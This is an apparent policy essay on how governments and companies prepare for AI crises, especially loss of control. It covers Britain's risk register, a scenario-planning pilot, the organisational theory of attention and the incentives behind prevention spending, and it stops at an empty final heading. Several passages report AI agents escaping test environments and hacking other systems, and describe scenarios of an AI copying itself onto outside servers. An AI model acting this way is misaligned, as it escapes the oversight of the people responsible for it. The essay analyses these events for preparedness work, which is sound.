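Mengesha and colleagues argue that the two-year horizon and the minimum likelihood exclude the kind of risk that advanced AI poses. Their point about the horizon is partly out of date, since the horizon now applies only to malicious acts. The Cabinet Office made this change in its 2023 register, after a review that drew on the Lords committee's inquiry.

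The minimum likelihood is also too low to exclude many risks. National security practitioners surveyed in 2026 gave a median estimate equivalent to about a 4% chance each year that AI operates outside human control, which is 4,000 times the minimum. Even a thousandth of their estimate would exceed the minimum. An Australian article in The Strategist, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10 to 20% over five years.

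AI is left out of the register today because officials class it as a chronic risk, and since the 2022 assessment they have included only acute ones. They made the change so that the register would be more useful to emergency planners, who can do little about a slow trend. But the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* acknowledged at the time that AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". An AI system copying itself across rented servers would be as sudden as most cyber attacks.

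In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios for losing control of AI. Jarvis replied that the existing one already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The new edition, published in July, added entries for attacks on data infrastructure, the failure of digital systems and interference in democracy. Its guide still lists AI among the chronic risks.

This is less damaging than it looks if other entries cover similar consequences. The government chooses a representative set of possible disasters and prepares for the consequences they share, such as a loss of power or many casualties. If a runaway AI system shut down hospital computers, many of the people who respond to cyber attacks would respond to that too. Ordering a developer to switch off a model, or finding every copy of it, would be less familiar to them.

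The scoring method is also hard to apply to AI. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents from data, modelling and expert analysis, and the likelihood of attacks from the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. An AI system acting against its operators' wishes has no long accident record and no human attacker whose intent an intelligence agency could assess. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for one risk, and plans to introduce changes from 2027.

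### A pilot for planning without forecasts

The August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues avoids the argument about likelihood altogether. It has four steps.

The first is to build a set of scenarios. The researchers chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyber attacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions were whether the AI was concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun improving itself. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they preferred the more severe. They ended up with 28 scenarios, chosen to cover very different futures rather than the most likely ones.

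The second step is to list 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and something to act on. For example, "contain" and "deployment" make the capability to contain an AI system that is already in use.

In the third step, raters judge each capability against each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the capability meet a need that the scenario creates?
2. Could a competent government put it to use in time without having prepared it?
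3. Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

Raters then score how much the capability would help and how much its use would harm others, each from 1 to 3. They write down their reasons before giving a score.

The last step turns the ratings into priorities. A government chooses a rule that reflects what it cares about, and each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies that rule. The pilot compared five rules.

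| Rule | When a scenario counts in a capability's favour |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability is relevant, helps at least moderately and does not do serious harm to others |
| Decisive only | It would change the course of the crisis without doing serious harm to others |
| Do no harm | It helps at least moderately and costs only the state's own money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least moderately and has no realistic substitute |
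| Worst case | It is load-bearing, and the scenario threatens human existence |

Suppose a capability is relevant in 20 of the 28 scenarios, would help at least moderately in 16 of those, and would do serious harm to others in 2 of the 16. Its score under the no-regret rule is 14 out of 28, or 0.5. The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each scenario is, but this means it treats all 28 as equally important.

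Mobilizing the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that holds up, ministers who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on what to do first. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination is useful in nearly every crisis but hardly ever ends one. Mobilizing institutions satisfied that rule in about one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed AI system satisfied it in about nine (32%).

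The pilot also suggests that Britain's classification of AI as a chronic risk may matter more in some AI crises than in others. The raters thought existing institutions could improvise part of the response to a biological or cyber attack. They were less hopeful about a loss of control over AI, where several of the measures would involve AI companies' computers and models.

These findings cover only 13 of the 65 capabilities, or 364 of the 1,820 pairings in the full table. The researchers say they ran out of time and do not hold strongly to the results. They describe the 13 as critical. If they started with the capabilities they thought most important, that choice would partly explain why they found that some crises need nearly all 13 at once. A different team would also have written different scenarios.

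The pilot estimates what a state would need, and its raters assumed a generically competent one. Someone would still have to audit what Britain, or any other country, actually has. But two of the researchers' recommendations would cost almost nothing, so a shortage of money would be a poor excuse for not having followed them. One is to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and the other is to check which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response.

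### What the British government has tested

In 2026 the British government reviewed all 23 of its emergency response capabilities. This review, the National Capabilities Assessment, comes closer to measuring preparedness than anything in the AI Safety Index, because officials had to compare those capabilities against a set of worst-case scenarios.

The assessment's results are internal. The Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" but does not say what they were. The assessment measures readiness for the scenarios in the government's planning assumptions. If those include no AI emergency, a good result would show only that general capabilities are sound. Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless call the assessment the only current route in Britain to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, so it matters whether the next one includes an AI scenario.

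Since 2023 the Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management, including over 155 of the most senior. In December 2025 it also piloted panels of outside experts who will scrutinize plans for the largest crises. Neither programme is specific to AI, but officials who have practised managing a crisis have less to learn when one happens.

Planning for AI itself is at an earlier stage. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that the Government Office for Science offers officials a structured way to explore how AI might develop by 2030. Mengesha and colleagues judge that every crisis in their set could happen in at least two of those five scenarios. But the government's scenarios do not list what the state would need to be able to do in them.

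Ministers have begun to speak more urgently about the problem. In March, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, relied heavily on research when answering Parliament about preparedness. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September Narayan told a party conference that testing AI models was "good but clearly insufficient". The minister was still sceptical about human extinction, saying that the steps needed to reach it were "quite significant and severe", so the call for stronger defences was mostly about cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. In December the Institute for Government, a British think tank, was still advising ministers in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

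### Safety spending

Preparedness requires money, but audits of AI developers reveal little about how much they budget for it. None of the six domains in the AI Safety Index covers spending, and OpenAI's framework identifies who decides the budget but sets no minimum.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Britain's £27 million AI research fund in less than half an hour.

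These figures indicate scale, but not the share of AI spending that goes to safety. The fund is only one part of what Britain spends, and research of this kind is not emergency preparedness. The companies' capital spending also pays for ordinary computing. Calculating a meaningful share would require each developer to publish what it spends on safety and on building models, using a common definition of safety work. Without a shared definition, a company could count the same engineers under either heading.

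### Evidence that governments and companies do act

The strongest evidence against the idea that awareness rarely leads to action comes from the second half of 2026. On 29 September, after AI agents broke out of test environments, developers signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

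The accord is still a promise, but it is more useful than most because it includes dates and names. In January anyone will be able to ask whether six companies have hired six auditors. It will take longer to find out whether the auditors are any good. The companies have to choose them before the standards exist, and an auditor may be reluctant to fail the company that selects and pays it.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped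 test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so the first cases may decide how effective these powers are.

These powers provide capacity that a voluntary pledge does not, since a company cannot withdraw from them when its competitors speed up. But they are mostly powers to investigate and punish. A fine imposed a year after an incident gives companies a reason to be careful, but it does not help anyone contain a runaway system during the incident. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar point about new duties to report serious AI incidents, which began in California in January 2026 and in the EU in August, and begin in New York in January 2027. Each relies on the authority that receives the report being able to work out what happened and respond.

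Companies have sometimes acted voluntarily. Two days before it published Ahmed's article, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI is one of the four companies whose pledges to pause the reviewers thought weaker than before. It evidently could still stop, at least for a while, but it did so after something had gone wrong, and the old pledges were meant to make companies stop before that point.

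Lawmakers' actions are harder to assess, because most of the visible ones take little effort. The campaign group ControlAI briefs lawmakers about the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and asks them to sign a public statement. In a January debate recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech. The speech put the risk on the parliamentary record and may have alerted peers who had not considered it.

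Signing a statement or giving a speech commits a lawmaker to very little. The government could have met the more specific request in February's question about the risk register by adding an entry, but it did not. To judge whether ControlAI's briefings lead to preparedness, somebody would have to follow the lawmakers who signed and count how many later proposed a law, amended a budget or pressed a department for its plan. They would also have to compare these lawmakers with similar ones whom ControlAI never briefed, since those who agree to a meeting about superintelligence may already have been planning to act.

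## How a known risk loses the competition for an organization's attention

A lawmaker can sign a statement about AI, or a minister or chief executive can tell a survey that the risk is serious, and then return to a schedule full of other business. Since the 1940s, researchers who study organizations have argued that what such people do next depends heavily on what reaches their desks, in what order and with what deadline. If they are right, an organization can neglect a risk for years even though nobody in it doubts that the risk is real.

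### Attention as the scarce resource

The argument began with Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his remark, from a 1971 essay, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Each report someone reads leaves less time for the others. Simon concluded that a new unit reduces the information load on the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A government that sets up an AI advisory body to publish a paper every fortnight may leave its ministers with less time to think about AI.

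In *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien describe how Simon's followers came to see organizations as a response to these limits. A hierarchy splits a problem too large for one person into jobs, and each job directs its holder's attention towards some things and therefore away from others.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March found that when a company's goals conflict, such as keeping production steady and giving every customer what they want, managers usually attend to one goal until another becomes more pressing, rather than working out the best compromise. They also argued that managers look for new solutions mainly when a problem forces them to, typically when results fall below a target, and stop at the first acceptable answer.

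A risk that has not yet caused losses does not push results below a target. If sales fall by 5%, somebody starts looking for the reason within weeks. A 4% annual chance of losing control of an AI system would, on average, produce no bad figure to investigate in 24 years out of 25.

### Ocasio's three principles

Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, turned these ideas into a theory of why companies do what they do. Attention, in this theory, means noticing and interpreting things and spending time and effort on them. It covers both issues (problems, opportunities and threats) and answers (the actions people have available). Three principles connect attention to behaviour:

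1. What decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on.
2. What they focus on depends on the situation they are in.
3. The organization's rules, resources and relationships determine which people, issues and answers come together in which situations.

Ocasio supports the second principle with experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People dropped less litter in clean places than in dirty ones, but they dropped least where there was a single piece of litter on the ground. They also littered less after seeing someone who was secretly working with the researchers drop litter in a clean place, whereas imitation would have made them litter more. Ocasio's explanation is that the lone piece of litter reminded people of a rule they already accepted, which changed their behaviour without changing their beliefs about littering.

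An AI warning could fail on any of the three principles. Suppose a government testing institute finds that a new model can copy itself onto outside servers, and it writes to the technology ministry. The letter is about AI, so it goes to the AI policy team, whose job is to attract investment and draft laws. The warning fails on structure, the third principle, because the emergency planners, who would know what to do with it, work in another department and never see it.

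If a diligent official does get the letter onto the agenda of the ministry's Monday meeting, the second principle applies. The meeting is for going through the week's parliamentary business. Everyone agrees the finding is alarming, and then they move on to Tuesday's vote. In an emergency exercise, the same people would have asked who could order the servers shut down.

The letter might reach the minister along with a strike, a leaked email and a budget due on Friday. The minister can act on only one or two of these. If the letter describes a danger without proposing a decision, the easiest response is to note it with concern. The letter then fails on the first principle because it gave the minister no answer to focus on.

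Ocasio points out that after an executive committee adopts a plan, other people still have to take many more steps to carry it out, and each step has to compete for attention again. A company may also view the same environment in terms of long-term threats when it writes its strategic plan and short-term cash flow when it decides on investments. It can therefore name AI as a top risk in one document and set aside no money to address it in another without anyone being hypocritical.

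People who concentrate on a few things work faster and more accurately, so Ocasio does not treat selective attention as a defect. An organization that gave equal time to every risk would probably handle all of them badly.

### A board with 60 slots

An example shows how much the rules for setting an agenda can matter. A board discusses five items at each monthly meeting, or 60 a year. Its secretary ranks 200 candidate items by deadline. Sixty fall due this year, five each month, and another 60 next year. The other 80, which include the risk of losing control of an AI system, have no deadline.

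The board discusses the 60 items that fall due this year. New items with deadlines join the list as fast as old ones leave it, so the 80 undated items never move up. The AI risk is undated, and it would not reach the agenda even if every member rated it ten out of ten, because the secretary ranks items by deadline, not importance. Choosing items by lot would give it a 30% chance of being discussed (60 out of 200). Doubling the number of meetings would not help, since the board would use the extra 60 slots for items due next year.

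The table shows what happens if the board changes its rules.

| Change | Discussions of the AI risk in a year | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The board discusses everything that falls due |
| Four slots for undated items, filled by lot | 5% chance of one | Four dated items lose their slots |
| One slot every quarter for AI risk | 4 | Four dated items lose their slots |
| An owner with no say over the agenda | 0 | Somebody can work on the risk outside the meetings |
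| A single deadline in June | 1 | One dated item loses its slot, and the AI risk then drops off the list |
| An owner who must report every six months | 2 | Two dated items lose their slots, and work can continue between reports |

Naming an owner doesn't by itself get a risk onto the agenda, though an owner with a budget could still achieve a good deal without the board. The easiest way to get an item onto the agenda is to give it a deadline, and the White House accord uses deadlines this way. But a deadline only helps while other items lack one. If all 80 undated items were given deadlines this year, there would be 140 items for 60 slots, and the secretary would need another way to choose.

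People also tend to deliver only what a deadline requires. A minister had to reply to February's parliamentary question about Britain's risk register, but nobody was required to add an entry on losing control of AI to the register, and nobody added one.

Real boards are less mechanical than this one, since a worried chair can put anything on the agenda. The example applies best to organizations whose leaders are so busy that deadlines determine most of their choices, as often happens in government.

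### The warning that Novo Nordisk's managers did not hear

In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Novo Nordisk, a Danish insulin maker, and found more than 100 breaches of its manufacturing rules. The insulin was fine, but the company could not document that it had made it as required. It threw away six months of production, lost about $50 million and had to ask its largest competitor, Eli Lilly, to supply its American customers.

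*Knowledge Gaps, Brokering and Learned Ignorance* (Rerup, 2002) describes how the company's own specialists saw the trouble coming and warned about it. They had heard about the FDA's tougher rules at American conferences. Around 1990 and 1991, they wrote internal reports saying that the company needed better quality control and that some of its factories could not be brought up to standard. Requests for investment followed, but Henrik Gürtler, later chief executive of the holding company, recalled that the requests sat with management "simply collecting dust".

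Rerup blames the company's structure and culture. Information could reach the top only through middle managers. Years of success had made many of them overconfident, and after a merger in 1989 top management did not allow open conflict. Some middle managers had lost their jobs in the reorganization, and those who remained knew their superiors wanted to hear that all was well.

*Attentional Triangulation*, Rerup's 2009 article on the same crisis, distinguishes three qualities of an organization's attention. Stability is whether people keep attending to an issue, vividness is how detailed a picture they have of it, and coherence is whether people at different levels attend to the same thing. Novo Nordisk lacked coherence because its specialists were focused on the FDA and its top managers on the merger.

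The company's remedy resembles the changes to the imaginary board. It appointed 14 experienced managers as "facilitators", roughly one for every thousand employees. Working in pairs, they interview about 40% of the staff in a unit, then agree with its managers on at least one improvement the managers will make and a deadline for it. They return to check that the work was done. Top management discusses their reports every month, so problems that used to get stuck in the middle of the hierarchy are now regularly on its agenda.

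It is harder to say whether this would prevent another crisis, because the 2002 paper had no similar company without facilitators for comparison. Rerup also interviewed mainly people who had built the new system or were running it. They were looking back on a failure they claimed to have fixed, and they approved the records of their own interviews. The company helped fund the research. The paper is still good evidence of how a warning stalled in one company.

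Novo Nordisk also differs from many organizations worried about AI, because its top managers largely did not know about the danger. Ministers who warn of AI in speeches have already heard the specialists, so they are more like the managers who saw the investment requests and did not approve them.

### Regulators and budgets

Larger studies suggest that regulators, too, struggle to give problems attention in proportion to their importance. In *Competition and Beyond*, Sullivan (2010) examined how the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, makes airline safety rules. According to a summary by Sullivan's university, HKUST (2011), different kinds of problems compete for officials' attention when they propose rules, and the kind with the most problems wins. New problems then create urgency, which affects how fast officials finish rules and leads them to favour simpler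 solutions. Sullivan measured simplicity partly by how few interest groups were involved.

If AI regulators behave the same way, they will give low priority to the risk of losing control of an advanced system, and could spend all year on AI without addressing it. Loss of control has produced far fewer incidents than fraud or wrong answers, and any rule about it would involve developers, cloud companies, security agencies and foreign governments.

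The press can also change how quickly officials act. *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013) examines how long two FDA divisions took to decide on warning letters. They took longer when media coverage of their consumer protection work was more favourable, and less time when it was more critical. Newspapers may have drawn officials' attention to neglected cases, or officials may have known about the cases all along and acted only when delay began to hurt the agency's reputation. The result fits an explanation based on interests as well as it fits one based on attention.

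Budgets are similarly uneven over decades. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner analysed yearly changes in American federal spending since the Second World War. If officials adjusted each programme in proportion to the news about it, and the news consisted of many small independent developments, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Instead, most budgets barely moved for years and then a few jumped, so there were more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones.

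They explain this partly by attention. Officials ignore a slowly growing problem because others are more urgent, then overcorrect when they finally notice how far it has gone. They also attribute some of it to the votes, vetoes and negotiations needed before money can be spent on a problem officials have noticed. These would hold budgets still and then let them change suddenly even if every official had been paying attention throughout. The pattern is real and probably important for AI, but we can't tell from the shape of a curve how much of it comes from attention.

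### Crises, windows and the Chatham House argument

If attention moves in jumps, advocates of preparedness need to know what sets off a jump and how long it lasts. The economist Anthony Downs described a typical sequence in 1972, using the environment as his main example. At first, only experts are alarmed about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, who also become confident that a solution is close. Their interest fades as they discover what the solution would cost, and another problem takes its place. But the agencies and programmes created during the period of enthusiasm often survive and keep some of the work going.

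John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed officials in Washington over several years, explained in 1984 why only some bursts of interest lead to laws. A "policy window" opens when people recognize a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, all at once. The window may close within months, so advocates who start drafting when it opens are usually too late. Successful advocates tend to have had a proposal ready for years.

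A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a neglected problem onto the agenda. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that AI governance may need one. Wilkinson and colleagues think governments have foreseen the dangers well enough, but international agreement has failed because the United States and China each want an advantage, other countries want access to the technology, and companies have more money and expertise than the bodies that might regulate them. They argue that a crisis could temporarily weaken these obstacles, so governments should have draft treaties, emergency powers and contacts between experts ready for it.

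Wilkinson and colleagues base the argument mainly on three cases. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new international Financial Stability Board, which grew out of an existing forum. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The British government then centralized its response to cyber attacks. Covid-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, yet they conclude that it produced few or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

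WannaCry is another example of the gap between awareness and preparedness. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many parts of the health service had not installed it.

From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues infer that a crisis is most likely to lead to reform if it:

- has a clear cause that is hard to deny;
- hurts all the major powers about equally;
- falls in a field where people already trust the technical experts;
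- falls in a field that already has institutions to coordinate a response.

An AI crisis could easily fail all four. If an AI system escaped from an American company, China could blame the company and the United States, experts would argue over what the system had been doing, and no international body would have the authority to settle the dispute. The result might look more like Covid-19 than the financial crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis guarantees nothing, which is why they want governments to prepare for one.

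Their evidence is weaker on whether a crisis is necessary. All three cases were crises, so they cannot show how often governments reform without one. Another of their examples suggests that governments sometimes do. American officials had drafted a plan to cut the use of a group of refrigerant gases years before other countries were ready for it, and in 2016, once the politics had shifted, governments agreed to the cuts without a disaster forcing them to.

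Events since the paper came out in March give its argument some support. Developers signed the White House accord within three months of the July 2026 AI incidents, which is quick for AI policy. But the accord is national and voluntary, and Wilkinson and colleagues were writing about binding international rules. The developers' promises will be tested when another subject takes over the news, and the result will depend on whether anyone has turned them into permanent jobs and budgets by then.

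Relying on a crisis works poorly for the worst AI risks, because people would have to survive the first one and still be able to learn from it. A draft treaty would be useless after a permanent loss of control. This approach works best for AI accidents that are bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from, and nobody can ensure that those happen first.

### Attention or interests

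All this evidence is harder to interpret because the attention-based view can explain both preparation and the lack of it, by saying that a company's structure did or did not bring the risk to the right people. Ocasio considers the theory's ability to explain both stability and change an advantage, but admits that it is still at an early stage and that its mechanisms are very general. More recent work has not entirely solved this problem. Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles and found the research that had grown out of the theory complex and incoherent. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, say the theory defines strategy as a pattern of attention, which comes close to making it true by definition that attention explains strategy.

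Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by measuring attention before they measure preparedness. They could count the minutes each board spends on AI risk this year, use the counts to predict which boards will have funded and rehearsed a response two years later, and check the predictions. If the counts predicted nothing, that would cast serious doubt on the theory that organizations fail to prepare because other matters take their attention.

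A more serious objection is that decision-makers may neglect a risk because acting on it would hurt their own interests. A chair who stands to lose from a discussion can keep it off the agenda and claim there is no time. Novo Nordisk's middle managers may have failed to understand the specialists, or they may have understood them and feared for their jobs. Ocasio's theory includes incentives among its "attention structures", the arrangements that steer people's time and effort. But this makes it harder to distinguish self-interest from inattention, because self-interest then counts as one more reason for not paying attention.

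*Inattention to rare events*, a 2015 working paper by Bartosz Maćkowiak and Mirko Wiederholt summarized by Macrosynergy, shows how limited attention and weak incentives can reinforce each other. In its model, managers can take in only so much information, so they focus on what is most worth knowing. If one event is ten times less likely than another, the loss from being unprepared for it must be more than ten times as large before it gets the same attention. Managers who would bear only part of the loss attend to rare events even less. They can then truthfully say that nobody saw the disaster coming, although their own interests shaped what they knew.

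Some evidence could still separate the two explanations, limited attention and self-interest. Limited attention should do the most harm when people are busiest. Overload is a good explanation if a ministry drops its AI planning during a war and resumes it afterwards, but a poor one if the plan also stalls in quiet months. An organization short of attention will also miss easy precautions along with difficult ones, while one protecting its interests should take the easy ones and resist the rest. Britain has not publicly named a lead institution for each type of AI crisis. Doing so would take very little money or effort, so the omission looks more like inattention. But the institution named would also get the blame if things went wrong, so departments may have their own reasons to leave the question open.

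An experiment would be more convincing. A government could randomly choose 20 of 40 public bodies that use AI and require their boards to discuss AI failures every quarter, without giving them more money or changing anyone's incentives. Two years later, it could check which of the 40 had rehearsed working without their AI systems. With groups this small, only a large difference would mean much, such as 12 of the chosen bodies having rehearsed and 4 of the others. If the 20 boards held their discussions and then did nothing, something other than a lack of attention had probably been stopping them.

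Limited attention may explain much of the neglect in busy ministries and in companies that only use AI. It is a much less convincing explanation for the companies that build AI. Their weakened pledges to pause are some evidence of this, since a company can hardly rewrite its policy on a risk without discussing it.

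## Why a decision-maker who believes the warning may still not pay

A company can understand a risk, believe the warning and still decline to pay for a safeguard, because the company would spend more on the safeguard than it would save. The same can be true of a minister, whose gains and losses are mostly in votes.

### The same safeguard for different buyers

Suppose an accident that would cause £10 billion of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, an average loss of £100 million a year. A safeguard that costs £20 million a year would halve the chance, saving £50 million a year on average. Society would be £30 million a year better off on average, so it should buy the safeguard.

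Now suppose the company that has to pay for the safeguard would bear only 20% of the damage. The company might be worth £2 billion and go bankrupt before compensating most of the victims. The safeguard then saves the company £10 million a year and costs it £20 million. Managers who care only about the company's money will refuse. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company bore at least 40% of the damage.

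Credit, in the form of praise, votes or new business, can change a decision to pay into a decision not to, or the reverse. The table shows this by counting credit as if it were worth money to the decision-maker.

| Who decides | Yearly benefit to them | Yearly cost to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | £50m | £20m | £30m gain |
| Someone who bears 40% of the damage | £20m | £20m | Breaks even |
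| Someone who bears 20% | £10m | £20m | £10m loss |
| Someone who bears 20% but would win back a quarter of that through praise for the clean-up | £7.5m | £20m | £12.5m loss |
| Someone who bears 20% and earns £12m of credit for being careful | £22m | £20m | £2m gain |

The decision-maker's time horizon matters too. Suppose the safeguard lasts 20 years but the buyer must pay the full £400 million upfront. It saves £1 billion over its life, or about £680 million if savings are discounted by 4% a year, so it is still worth buying. A chief executive who expects to leave in five years, and ignores everything after that, counts only £250 million of savings and refuses, even if the company would bear all the damage. If the company would bear only 20%, they count £50 million, an eighth of the price.

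Real people are not this selfish, and some will pay because they would feel responsible for the deaths or because they and their families could be among the victims. But these motives have to outweigh a financial or political reason to do nothing. For elected officials, the strength of that reason depends on what voters reward.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tried to measure this using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For counties in every state except Alaska, they combined data on the vote for the president's party, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on relief (such as payments to farmers for lost crops) and on preparedness (such as flood control). They counted damage and spending over the three years before each election. Their method compares each county with itself over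 time and removes national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result.

Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote share of the president's party, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal budget also favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

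The neglected spending seems to have been a bargain. A 1% ($6.7 million) increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles led to about 0.105% ($49.4 million) less damage in the next. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, allowing for interest and wear, and arrived at about $15 per dollar spent.

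The $15 is an estimate, and the study's margin of error runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average across all the projects the government funded, so if officials chose the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would prevent less damage. But even $3 for each $1 spent would be a good return.

Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one term, when it should have been clearer which president was responsible. Nor did they respond more strongly to large projects, which are harder to overlook, or to spending in the last year before an election. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief that went to communities, such as grants for clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters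 would reward a grant to strengthen their own roofs.

Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found a similar result among French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster reduced a mayor's chance of winning. Prevention plans could soften the damage to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for having them. Voters did reward investment spending and lower debt.

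### Rational voters can produce the same result

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because voters seem to value spending only after the damage is done. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that politicians can underspend on prevention even when voters are not short-sighted. In the model, voters do not know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

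Distrust can keep honest politicians from paying for protection, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 politicians in 100 are corrupt and will always build a flood wall, because a friend owns the construction company. The other 80 are honest and build only if the wall is needed, which is half the time. Then 60 politicians build walls, and 20 of those, or a third, are corrupt. A replacement picked at random has a 20% chance of being corrupt, so voters who cannot judge whether a wall was needed do better by voting out whoever built it. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs learn not to build, which makes anyone who still does look even more suspicious.

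In *Who Do You Trust?*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023) ran a laboratory game in which "citizens" could contribute money to prevent a disaster. Only a "leader" knew how much prevention cost, and the leader could exaggerate. When leaders could profit from surplus contributions, citizens trusted them less and gave less. An agency that asks for emergency powers over AI companies could meet the same suspicion, even from people who accept that the danger is real.

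### Voters who say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, after interest in Covid-19 had faded. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned either, 30% brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief.

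The researchers also asked people how likely they were to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

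This experiment leaves out most of what makes preparedness politically difficult. All the participants knew what the governor had spent, and they had little else to consider except whether they had voted for the governor last time. Real voters may never hear about a flood wall, and they also have to choose between parties and worry about prices.

Referendums are better evidence, because voters are deciding whether to spend real money. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures referred to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Nine passed (82%), compared with 75% of all measures legislatures referred to voters in general elections over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%, so prevention was probably about as popular as other measures. But a referendum also draws every voter's attention to a project such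 as a flood wall, which an ordinary budget does not.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials who assume that voters will not reward prevention, "you are wrong". That goes too far, because Healy and Malhotra measured real votes and found no reward, as did Morvan and Paty. The results can all be right if voters like prevention but rarely learn who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage to rule it out.

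Healy and Malhotra did find one hint that visibility helps. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points better in those counties than in others. But the government chose the communities, so something else about them could explain the difference.

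Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief and set budgets accordingly. A poll of their constituents might do more to persuade these legislators to fund preparedness than another report on the hazard.

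### What this means for an official worried about AI

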